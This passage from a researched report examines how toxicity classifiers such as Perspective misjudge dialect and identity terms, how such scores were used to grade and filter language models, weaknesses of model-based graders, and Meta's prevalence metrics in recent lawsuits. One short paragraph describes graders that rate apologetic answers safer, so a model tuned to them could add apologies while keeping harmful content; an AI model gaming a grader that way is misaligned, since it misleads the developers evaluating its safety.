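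The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though it flagged almost half of the tweets in that dialect that raters had not labelled offensive. Raters had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, so a classifier that flags most tweets in the dialect will usually agree with them. Breaking accuracy down by dialect would therefore have suggested that the classifier favoured Black users.

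The pattern also appeared in tweets outside the two collections. On average, the classifiers rated tweets in African American English about twice as likely to be offensive or abusive as tweets in White-aligned English. Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race, so the researchers also used tweets by people who had reported their own race. The first classifier was about 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. These comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

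Sap and colleagues tested whether the raters' judgement was part of the cause. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
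|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the rater | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the declines are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. Raters labeled the same tweets differently depending on what they knew, so a classifier trained on the first set of labels would learn to flag more of them. About three quarters of the raters were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

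The experiment has another weakness. The extra instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples from African American English. Some workers may simply have followed this hint. The result is good evidence that instructions change the labels, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect.

Perspective showed a similar pattern. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless.

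### HateCheck

Identity words and dialect were already suspected sources of error. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) searched for faults more systematically in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 sets of short test sentences. Eighteen sets express hate in different ways, such as threats, slurs or deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate.

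Five trained annotators checked each sentence. The researchers dropped any sentence if fewer than four annotators agreed with its intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences. They tested Perspective in December 2020, using its score for attacks on someone's identity and a threshold of 0.5. They also tested SiftNinja, a commercial product from the company Two Hat, and two research models, one of which is in the table.

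| Share classified correctly | Perspective | SiftNinja | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% | 75.5% |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% | 36.0% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 84.1% | 100% | 20.6% |
| Positive statements about a group | 54.0% | 100% | 21.7% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 28.4% | 18.5% | 39.5% |
| Quoting hate in order to denounce it | 15.6% | 79.8% | 26.6% |
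| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% |

Perspective flagged most of the hateful sentences, but also most of the sentences objecting to hate. SiftNinja made few false alarms mainly because it flagged very little, and it missed more than 95% of direct threats. A threshold above 0.5 might have kept Perspective from flagging some harmless sentences, while also causing it to miss more hate.

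Perspective's accuracy differed widely between kinds of sentence, but it was about 80% for each of the seven groups in the test, including women and immigrants. Breaking the results down by group, the usual remedy for a misleading average, would therefore not have revealed these differences.

HateCheck can reveal a model's weaknesses, but Röttger and colleagues warn against treating a good result as proof that the model works. Passing a set of sentences shows only that the model lacks the weakness which that set tests for.

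### Whether artificial sentences exaggerate the problem

A developer could reasonably object that controlled tests overstate the errors in real traffic, because few people post sentences like "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and two thirds of the HateCheck sentences are hateful, far more than on an ordinary website. Some evidence supports this objection. When Sap and colleagues ran Perspective on the two rated collections, its toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45. On random tweets from two other collections, the correlations with dialect and with the author's race were only about 0.05.

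Borkan and colleagues found that both versions of Perspective showed more bias around identity words on real comments than on template sentences, and largely for the same groups. One likely reason is that the templates are very simple. Real comments also refer to groups indirectly, for example by mentioning same-sex marriage, and a list of identity words would miss these references.

Tests on real comments have their own drawback, because they depend on raters' labels. If raters wrongly label a harmless tweet in African American English as offensive, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Almost everyone agrees on the right label for a HateCheck sentence, so a classifier's error is much harder to blame on the raters. Annotators called only 23 of the original 3,901 sentences unrealistic, and no more than one annotator objected to any of them.

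Artificial sentences are good evidence that a fault exists and of what triggers it, but they cannot show how often it occurs. To measure that, a website would need to carefully label a random sample of its own comments. Even a rare type of comment can matter at Perspective's scale of 500 million requests a day. In the Wikipedia data, roughly one comment in 500 was harmless and contained the word "gay". If the same were true of Perspective's traffic, which may be quite different, about a million comments a day would be at risk of a false positive.

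The harm also depends on what a website does with the toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues point out that automatically removing high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others.

### Who found the faults

Jigsaw's staff wrote both the paper on identity words and the one on subgroup AUC. The company also released the 1.8 million comments and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers. They add that the amount of criticism Perspective has received does not show that it was worse than products nobody can inspect.

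Users reported the problem with identity words after Jigsaw's own checks had missed it, and Jigsaw credited the public demonstration page in its slides with helping the team find and fix problems. By September 2017, Fortune was reporting concerns about racial bias in the tool. A critic complained in the AI Incident Database that Jigsaw had responded by labelling low scores "not toxic" on the demonstration page without fundamentally changing the model. That may have been Jigsaw's first response, but it later retrained the model with the added harmless text.

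### Current models and the closure

Recent studies still find similar errors in Perspective. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) found significant racial and gender differences in its performance on messages to American state politicians. Hartmann and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which Perspective labelled replies to hate as hateful and missed hate that readers need background knowledge to recognise. One study they review found that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world settings, but still better than academic models did.

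It is less clear how well the alternatives perform. Unitary's Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions. Its documentation warns that it may score swearing as toxic regardless of the author's intent and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the operator write the definition of harmful content. That definition could allow reclaimed slurs or hate speech quoted to denounce it, but the operator would still have to test whether the models apply it correctly. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test any of these models, so their review is much stronger evidence about Perspective than about its successors.

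Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes Perspective's closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and is offering no direct help with moving to another service. As of early December 2026, Perspective is in its last month of operation.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave raters. The scores will let researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts. But unless Jigsaw releases the models, nobody will be able to change a word in one of the texts and see how Perspective would have scored the new version.

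## Human ratings set against toxicity scores

Most tests of toxicity classifiers treat one answer per comment as correct, usually the majority vote of several raters. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also scored a classifier against each rater's own opinion. They built it using a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition and tested it on Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments. Its AUC was 0.97 against the majority votes and 0.73 against individual opinions.

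### Three votes to two

Suppose three of five raters call a comment toxic. The majority label is "toxic", so a classifier that predicts "toxic" gets full credit, just as it would if all five had agreed. The label also depends partly on which raters happened to be chosen. If 60% of all potential raters would call the comment toxic, a new random group of five would produce the opposite label about one time in three.

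But raters also misread comments and change their minds, so counting both dissenters as errors by the classifier would be too harsh. Gordon and colleagues try to estimate each rater's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they rated the same comment many times without remembering it. They can do this because the Jigsaw data include about 100,000 ratings from people who judged the same comment more than once.

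Let *f* be the probability that a rating differs from the rater's primary label. Two ratings by the same person disagree when exactly one of them differs from that label, which has probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). Raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments as divisive as this one, so *f* is about 0.176.

Now let *s* be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The "toxic" votes come from people in that share who did not slip and from other people who did:

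0.6 = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

This gives *s* = 0.65, so a classifier that says "toxic" agrees with about 65% of people. (Five votes are too few to establish this for one comment, but the method averages over many.)

The table applies the correction to the competition design and to an imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority vote.

| | AUC | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
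| Competition design, majority votes | 0.97 | 53% | 17% |
| Competition design, individual views | 0.73 | 51% | 50% |
| Perfect majority predictor, individual views | 0.73 | 77% | 51% |

Even the perfect predictor misses half of the individual "toxic" judgements, because those judgements concern comments that most raters found acceptable. Better engineering cannot remove that disagreement. A website has to make one decision about each comment, so a dissenting rater doesn't prove that the developer made a mistake. But far fewer readers would agree with the decisions than an AUC of 0.97 might suggest.

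The 0.73 figure is uncertain, because another way of estimating raters' slips raised the perfect predictor's AUC to 0.81. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated a comment at least three times. It closed only about a third of the gap in AUC between single ratings and the raters' usual answers. They call the perfect predictor's results the best any classifier could achieve, which is not quite right for AUC, because a system that ranked comments by how many people object to them could do better than one that only answers yes or no.

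A majority vote on toxicity overrules some groups more often than others. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed letting a website's moderators choose whose views the classifier should follow. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, this approach changed 14% of toxicity decisions.

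### A safety metric for language models

Jigsaw built Perspective for comments that people write, but AI developers also began to use it on the output of language models. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, a quarter from each of four ranges of Perspective score, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 short continuations, which Perspective scores.

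The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. On harmless prompts, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50%.

Judging a model by the worst of 25 continuations makes sense if one toxic continuation is enough to do harm, but it also picks out the classifier's worst mistakes. If Perspective wrongly gave 2% of harmless continuations a score above 0.5, and these errors were independent, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still be rated toxic on about 40% of prompts.

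Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgement on 100 texts from the web and 100 from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. They agreed with it on 88% of the web texts and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. The samples are too small to establish that Perspective did worse on machine-written text, but an error rate of one in five is high for a test that reports the maximum of 25 scores.

Companies soon included the test in their reports on new models. Google used it in *GLaM* (2021) and Meta in *OPT* (2022). OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than rival models from Google and OpenAI. Meta published that result and still gave researchers access to the model.

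There is better evidence that the scores influenced training. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

A low toxicity score also holds only under the conditions tested. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4 produced a high-scoring continuation for 0.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 31% for the largest GPT-3 model. When the researchers added instructions that encouraged toxic language, GPT-4's figure rose to 100%.

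### Tuning a model to the score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lowered language models' toxicity scores and then asked people to judge the results. They trained a model on web text, then trained other versions after removing every document that Perspective scored above a chosen limit. They also filtered the output by allowing the model up to four attempts and using a separate classifier to choose among them.

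| Share of prompts with at least one high-scoring continuation | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest filter on training text | 17% | 41% |
| Strictest filter on training text, plus output filter | 1% | 8% |

For each version, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. Their ratings improved too, and the average human rating broadly followed the average Perspective score. The score was therefore a reasonable guide to whether these methods worked at all.

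Perspective's scores were a poor guide to the toxicity that remained after interventions to reduce it. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people considered far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest interventions most were false positives. With the strictest filter on training data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Part of this follows from the base rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, about 90% of the flags are correct. If retraining cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, only about 29% of the flags are correct, although the classifier hasn't changed. Optimising for a low score may also contribute, because it removes the toxicity Perspective recognises and leaves the harmless text it wrongly flags. The experiment doesn't separate these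 effects, but either way a developer who pushed the score lower would increasingly be removing harmless text.

### What the models lost

The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents. The resulting model predicted web text about as badly as a model 30% of its size trained on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The standard model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered versions did worse on text about female actors. Filtering also worsened predictions more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest decline for Hispanic Americans. Predictions declined more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

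Perspective's toxicity scores gave a misleading comparison of the dialects. After the strictest training filter, the model produced a high-scoring continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English, which would suggest that it still wrote more toxic text in response to Black Americans' dialect. Human raters found almost no toxicity in either case (2% and 4%), and the difference between their two figures is well within the margin of error for 100 samples of each.

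In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage from four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

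To compare dialects, the researchers used pairs of tweets with equivalent content, one of them in African American English. Ordinary GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African American English tweets as on their counterparts. With another method at its strongest tested setting, the ratio was almost 400. That is an extreme case, but the gap grew steadily as the researchers increased the method's strength. Training on website comments and testing on tweets may account for some of the increase in perplexity, but that alone wouldn't explain why the increase was so much larger for one dialect.

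Crowd workers compared continuations from the altered models with ones from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect, and rated the altered models less toxic but generally less fluent. With all four methods, continuations were more likely to be off topic when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blame the same faulty associations in the training labels that affect toxicity classifiers. They also cite a deployed product, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

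These experiments used small models from 2019 to 2021, so their figures don't describe current chatbots. The more general problem is using the same classifier to filter a model's training text and to grade the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective. If the classifier mistakes harmless text about gay people for toxic text, the filter will remove it, and the same classifier will give a better toxicity score to a model that avoids the subject.

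### Rankings that changed by themselves

A published toxicity score also depended on when Perspective had produced it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676. Jigsaw had been retraining its models and did not announce every update.

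This affected HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that compared 37 language models. Its organisers scored each model's output when they added the model and kept that score, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored output in April 2023, the share of text rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its output rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

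Many of the score changes were tiny, and the least toxic models (mostly from Cohere, where the researchers worked) hardly moved. The ranking was therefore still useful for telling the best models from the worst, but not for choosing between two in the middle.

Comparisons between methods for reducing toxicity had the same problem, because researchers often copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. One method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when rescored only months after publication. Part of a new method's apparent advantage could therefore come from a more lenient version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text and the date of scoring, and rescoring everything before comparing methods.

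Rescoring will become impossible when Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Researchers will still be able to compare models whose output they scored at the same time, but they won't be able to add a new model to the comparison or check whether a difference between old scores came from an update. The archive of Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues released covers existing texts, so it won't include scores for future models' output. Anyone who has stored output from several models has until the end of the month to rescore all of it.

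### Why developers still use automatic scores

People cannot rate text at the scale of automatic scoring. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces 2.5 million continuations. If three people rated each one and took 15 seconds per rating, rating a single model would take about 15 years of full-time work. Perspective was free and returned a score in about a tenth of a second, so it could score the same continuations one at a time in less than three days. Automatic scoring also spares people from reading abuse. DeepMind let its raters opt out of the toxicity task, and some did.

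Automatic graders can also be more consistent than people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a consistency of 0.97 out of 1 for language models rating toxicity, compared with 0.93 for human raters. But a consistent grader repeats its mistakes, so averaging over millions of texts does not remove them.

Developers can use human ratings and toxicity scores together. DeepMind's raters saw only 300 continuations per version of the model. The researchers deliberately oversampled high-scoring ones, then weighted the results to correct for this. The sample was enough to show that most of the remaining high scores were wrong, with a tiny fraction of the work of rating everything.

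### Language models as graders

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's output, and small checks against human ratings have had good results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the grader agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports 86.7% agreement between graders and people on final answers, and 84.3% between people. These checks used only 90 and 80 examples, respectively, so they could easily have missed a rare but serious fault.

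A high agreement rate can also be close to what chance would produce. If 85% of the examples are harmful, a grader that calls everything harmful will be right 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader of mental health advice agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of examples, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

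Human ratings also depend on which people a developer asks. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), automatic safety ratings of images had almost no correlation (0.02) with ratings from a deliberately diverse group of people. The correlation rose to 0.23 when the researchers told the rating model which demographic group's view to represent.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether wording could bias 11 graders. Each grader compared two copies of the same answer, one with an apology and a refusal added before the full original text, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. When it compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers shifted the result by 15 percentage points. Graders that agreed more with people were not reliably less affected, so high agreement doesn't rule out this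 fault. A developer who tuned a model to such a grader might end up with more apologies and the same harmful content.

Newer models have other faults. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate comments from a collection that 11,143 people had rated for hate speech. The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but they were less likely to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. A platform that replaced its human raters with one of these models and kept its old threshold could therefore miss some of the worst comments.

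Using a panel of several models helps only partly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed better with people and were harder to fool, but apologies still influenced even the best panels. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypes were, and their ratings typically varied much less than people's. A panel of models can therefore appear to agree on questions that divide people.

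## Leaked documents and user surveys on content moderation

Researchers could test Perspective by sending it text. They can't do that with the software that moderates Facebook, so outsiders have mostly had to judge it by statistics that the company publishes every quarter. In 2021 leaked documents revealed what Facebook's own staff thought of the software, and lawsuits have since brought out surveys of users. Both look far worse than the published figures. (Facebook's parent company, which also owns Instagram, has called itself Meta since October 2021.)

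### Proactive rate and prevalence

A platform's proactive rate is the share of removed content that it found before a user reported it, so the rate can be high even when the platform removes very little. Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts and removes 40, of which its software found 39 before users reported them. Its proactive rate is 97.5%, but it has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. The rate would be the same if the platform had removed all 1,000 posts, with its software finding 975 first and users reporting the other 25.

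Kantor explains in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook estimates the prevalence of hate speech, meaning the share of content views that go to posts breaking its hate speech rules, by having reviewers label a sample of what people see. It counts views because one post may reach a huge audience while another reaches a handful of people. The first published estimate, for July to September 2020, was 0.10% to 0.11%, or about one view in 1,000. Because the sample comes from everything people see, it includes hateful posts that the detection software missed.

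Many people can see hateful posts even when prevalence is low. If 0.05% of views are of hateful posts and the views are independent, someone who sees 2,000 posts a week has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9995^2000) of seeing at least one. But hateful posts probably reach some people far more than others. In the table, everyone sees 2,000 posts a week and overall prevalence is always 0.05%.

| Who sees hateful posts | Prevalence for those people | Share of all users who see at least one in a week |
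|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.05% | 63% |
| Half of users | 0.1% | 43% |
| One user in ten | 0.5% | 10% |

In the last row, each affected user sees about ten hateful posts a week. A single prevalence figure cannot distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show how many people see hateful posts or how many posts the worst-affected users see.

### The 2021 documents

In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* summarises the findings. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the posts Facebook's software removed accounted for 2% of hate speech views. The engineer thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team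 estimated that the hate speech figure was 3% to 5%, and that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

A few months before the second estimate, Kantor wrote that Facebook proactively detected about 95% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% at the end of 2017. Kantor defined the measure correctly, and it doesn't contradict the internal estimates, because it is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed, while they are shares of all the hate speech on the platform. But a reader who saw this increase could easily have concluded that Facebook now caught nearly all hate speech.

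The internal estimates also have weaknesses. They cover only automated removals, so they leave out posts that software found and a person then deleted. If staff counted only the views a post received before its removal, faster removal would make the system look worse, since a post deleted at once has no views. Still, for the removal rate to approach the proactive rate, Facebook would have had to remove about 20 times as much as its staff estimated.

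The documents also revealed that in 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. Fox Business reports that this made the software look more successful in Facebook's public statistics than it was. Such statistics can rise when complaints fall, even if the software doesn't improve.

| | Before the change | After the change |
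|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed after software found them | 39 | 39 |
| Removed after a user's report | 13 | 1 |
| Proactive rate | 75% | 97.5% |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 5.2% | 4% |

Facebook may have had a good reason to spend less time on complaints. According to Kantor, users often report things they merely dislike, such as posts about a rival sports team or spoilers for a television programme. But after the change, a rise in the proactive rate was no longer good evidence that the software had improved, though the change does not prove that anyone meant to raise the rate.

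### Facebook's reply

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, denied that the technology was inadequate or that the company deliberately misrepresented its progress. Rosen, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, made these arguments:

- Prevalence is the most important measure because it shows how much hate speech people actually see. It had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views, and Facebook credited better AI with a significant part of the drop.
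- Removal is only one of Facebook's tools. When the software suspects hate speech but isn't confident enough to delete a post, Facebook may show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. It may also stop recommending groups, pages and people that regularly post such material.
- The threshold for automatic removal has to be high. With a lower one, Facebook would delete more posts by people who describe or condemn the hate speech they have experienced.
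- The proactive rate, by then over 97%, does not show what the software misses. Facebook uses prevalence to measure its own work and publishes the same measure.

Rosen added that Facebook had asked outside experts to assess its measures and had committed to an independent audit.

The defence of reduced distribution is sound, because Facebook could have removed as little hate speech as its engineers estimated and still have halved what people saw. Suppose 1,000 hateful posts would get 100 views each out of 100 million views in total, a prevalence of 0.1%. If the platform removes 40 of them before anyone sees them and halves the audience of the rest, hateful posts get 48,000 views instead of 100,000, and prevalence falls to 0.048%.

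The argument about the threshold is also reasonable. Perspective wrongly flagged most of the HateCheck test sentences that quoted hate speech to denounce it, so a platform that deleted posts on such evidence would silence many critics of hate speech. The drawback of the milder approach is that the post stays up and, as Fox Business notes, the account behind it goes unpunished.

Rosen didn't dispute the estimate of 3% to 5% or mention the changes to user reporting. He also attributed the fall in prevalence to enforcement, although it can fall for other reasons. If people watched twice as many harmless videos and saw the same number of hateful posts, prevalence would halve. It would also fall if Facebook narrowed its definition of hate speech. That doesn't seem to explain the drop in 2020 and 2021, because according to Kantor, the definition had been getting wider. Outsiders could not rule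 out a change in what people watched, because they had no figures for total views.

### What Instagram's users reported

In mid-2021 Meta surveyed Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Staff called the survey BEEF, short for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Several American states have since cited it in lawsuits against the company. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, filed in 2023, contrasts the survey with a published estimate that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke the rules against bullying and harassment.

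| In the past seven days on Instagram | All users | Aged 13–15 | Aged 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 28.3% | 27.2% | 29.4% |
| Were bullied | 8.1% | 10.8% | not quoted |
| Received unwanted advances | 11.9% | 13.0% | 14.1% |

In their complaints, the states make a similar comparison for self-harm. Meta reported that content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury made up less than 0.05% of views, while 6.7% of surveyed Instagram users said they had seen self-harm content within a week.

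Tennessee alleges that Meta uses low prevalence figures to create "the façade that Instagram is a safe platform", and that the problem is worst among young users. The survey supports the second claim for being bullied and receiving unwanted advances, but teenagers were about as likely as everyone else to witness bullying.

### Why both sets of figures can be true

The 0.05% figure is a share of views and the 28% figure is a share of people over a week, so the contrast between them is less damning than it looks. If 0.055% of views are of posts that break the bullying rules, someone who sees about 600 posts a week, or 86 a day, has a 28% chance of seeing at least one. For self-harm content, at a prevalence of 0.05%, seeing about 140 posts a week would produce the survey's 6.7%. Both calculations assume views are independent. If rule-breaking posts cluster, people would have to see more posts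 for the figures to match.

The two measures could disagree even if reviewers and users had the same idea of bullying, which they probably don't. The measures also differ in other ways.

| | Prevalence | User survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | views | people, over seven days |
| Who decides what is harmful | reviewers who apply Meta's rules | the users themselves |
| Who is in the sample | heavy users count for more, because they view more | users who answer the survey |

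Tennessee says that most of the bullying on Instagram doesn't violate the rules. This is plausible, though the figures alone can't establish it. A sarcastic comment under a girl's photograph may be obvious bullying to her and her classmates, yet look harmless to a reviewer who knows none of them. Even if the reviewer recognises it as bullying, the prevalence estimate gives the same weight to the girl seeing the comment as to a stranger seeing it. Prevalence is therefore a particularly poor measure of harm to the person a post targets.

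The survey has its own sources of error. People may misremember when something happened, and those who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer. Users also disagree about what bullying is, much as raters disagree about toxicity. But even if the true share of users who were bullied was half what the survey found, it would still be about one in 25 each week.

### Béjar's objection

Arturo Béjar led engineering for Facebook's Protect and Care team until 2015 and advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. According to the Tennessee complaint, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in 2021 to warn them about the gap between prevalence and what users experience, and they ignored the email.

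Béjar later told the state's investigators that whenever company spokespeople answer questions about harm with prevalence statistics, "they're minimizing the harms that people are experiencing". Asked whether he believed Zuckerberg and other leaders focused on prevalence because it created a distorted picture, Béjar answered, "I do". This is an informed opinion about other people's motives, which is weaker evidence than a document by one of those leaders would be. Rosen wrote that Facebook also used prevalence to manage its own work. If so, the measure was not only for public relations.

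Meta's handling of the survey is more troubling. The Tennessee Attorney General quotes an employee who wrote in September 2021 that the company was sharing the results only in private groups "to avoid leaks", including a secret group of 66 people. Meta had an obvious reason to fear leaks, since the Journal had begun publishing Haugen's documents that month. But Meta was publishing a new prevalence figure every quarter, and the public couldn't compare it with the survey results.

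Béjar testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that platforms should have to measure harm as users experience it and publish the results. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in New Mexico's case against Meta, suggested that the company could also ask users more often what they value and measure this over longer periods than its usual short experiments cover.

Meta would still need prevalence to tell whether its software is reducing the amount of rule-breaking content, because prevalence doesn't depend on anyone's memory as a survey does. But a survey would give parents a much better estimate of how often teenagers have bad experiences on Instagram. Managers could manipulate survey results too, for instance by changing the wording of a question, so Meta should publish the questions along with the results.

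### New Mexico's first jury

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for exposing children to sexual exploitation and addictive features. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, he alleged that Meta relied on a flawed prevalence metric that "materially underreported harmful content". Meta told Fortune (2024) that the complaint mischaracterised its work with "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

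The trial began in February 2026. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had wanted about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026). Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and would appeal.

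The jury's number counts young people whom Meta failed to inform properly, whichever statement or omission was to blame. The court's later ruling, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), explains that the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because they didn't know about the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. Béjar had described Meta's enforcement reports to the jurors, so prevalence was part of the evidence, but the verdict did not rule on it specifically. Some jurors may have thought the metric misleading, and others may have given it no weight.

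### The judge's findings on prevalence

In May 2026 Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that they were. This time the judge also made a finding on the enforcement reports, calling them "insufficient to disclose" the platforms' risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations.

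One reason was that few users would come across the reports. They are in a "Transparency Center" with no direct link from Meta's home page. In the app, a user has to open a menu, choose the help section and find the community guidelines. Meta doesn't show or link to the reports when someone signs up.

Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, gave the other reason. He testified that the reports measure Meta's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common those problems are, so teenagers cannot learn from them how often users encounter suicide content, eating disorders or sexual exploitation.

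Lubin's description fits the proactive rate better than prevalence. According to Kantor, Facebook estimates the prevalence of hate speech from a sample of everything people view, so the sample should include posts that the software missed. But Meta does control the rules that reviewers apply to the sample. The judge's conclusion still holds, because a teenager can have a very bad experience without anyone breaking those rules. The judge found that the reports told young users too little, but did not find that Meta had miscalculated prevalence or published false figures.

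Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment. Meta must also show every user in New Mexico a banner with links to its safety pages, at least once a month for adults and once a week for under-18s. One link leads to the Transparency Center, so many more people may now find the reports that the judge considered inadequate. The order doesn't require Meta to publish user surveys, but Meta must keep its data library open to researchers, and university review boards will decide which researchers qualify.

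### New numbers in the court's order

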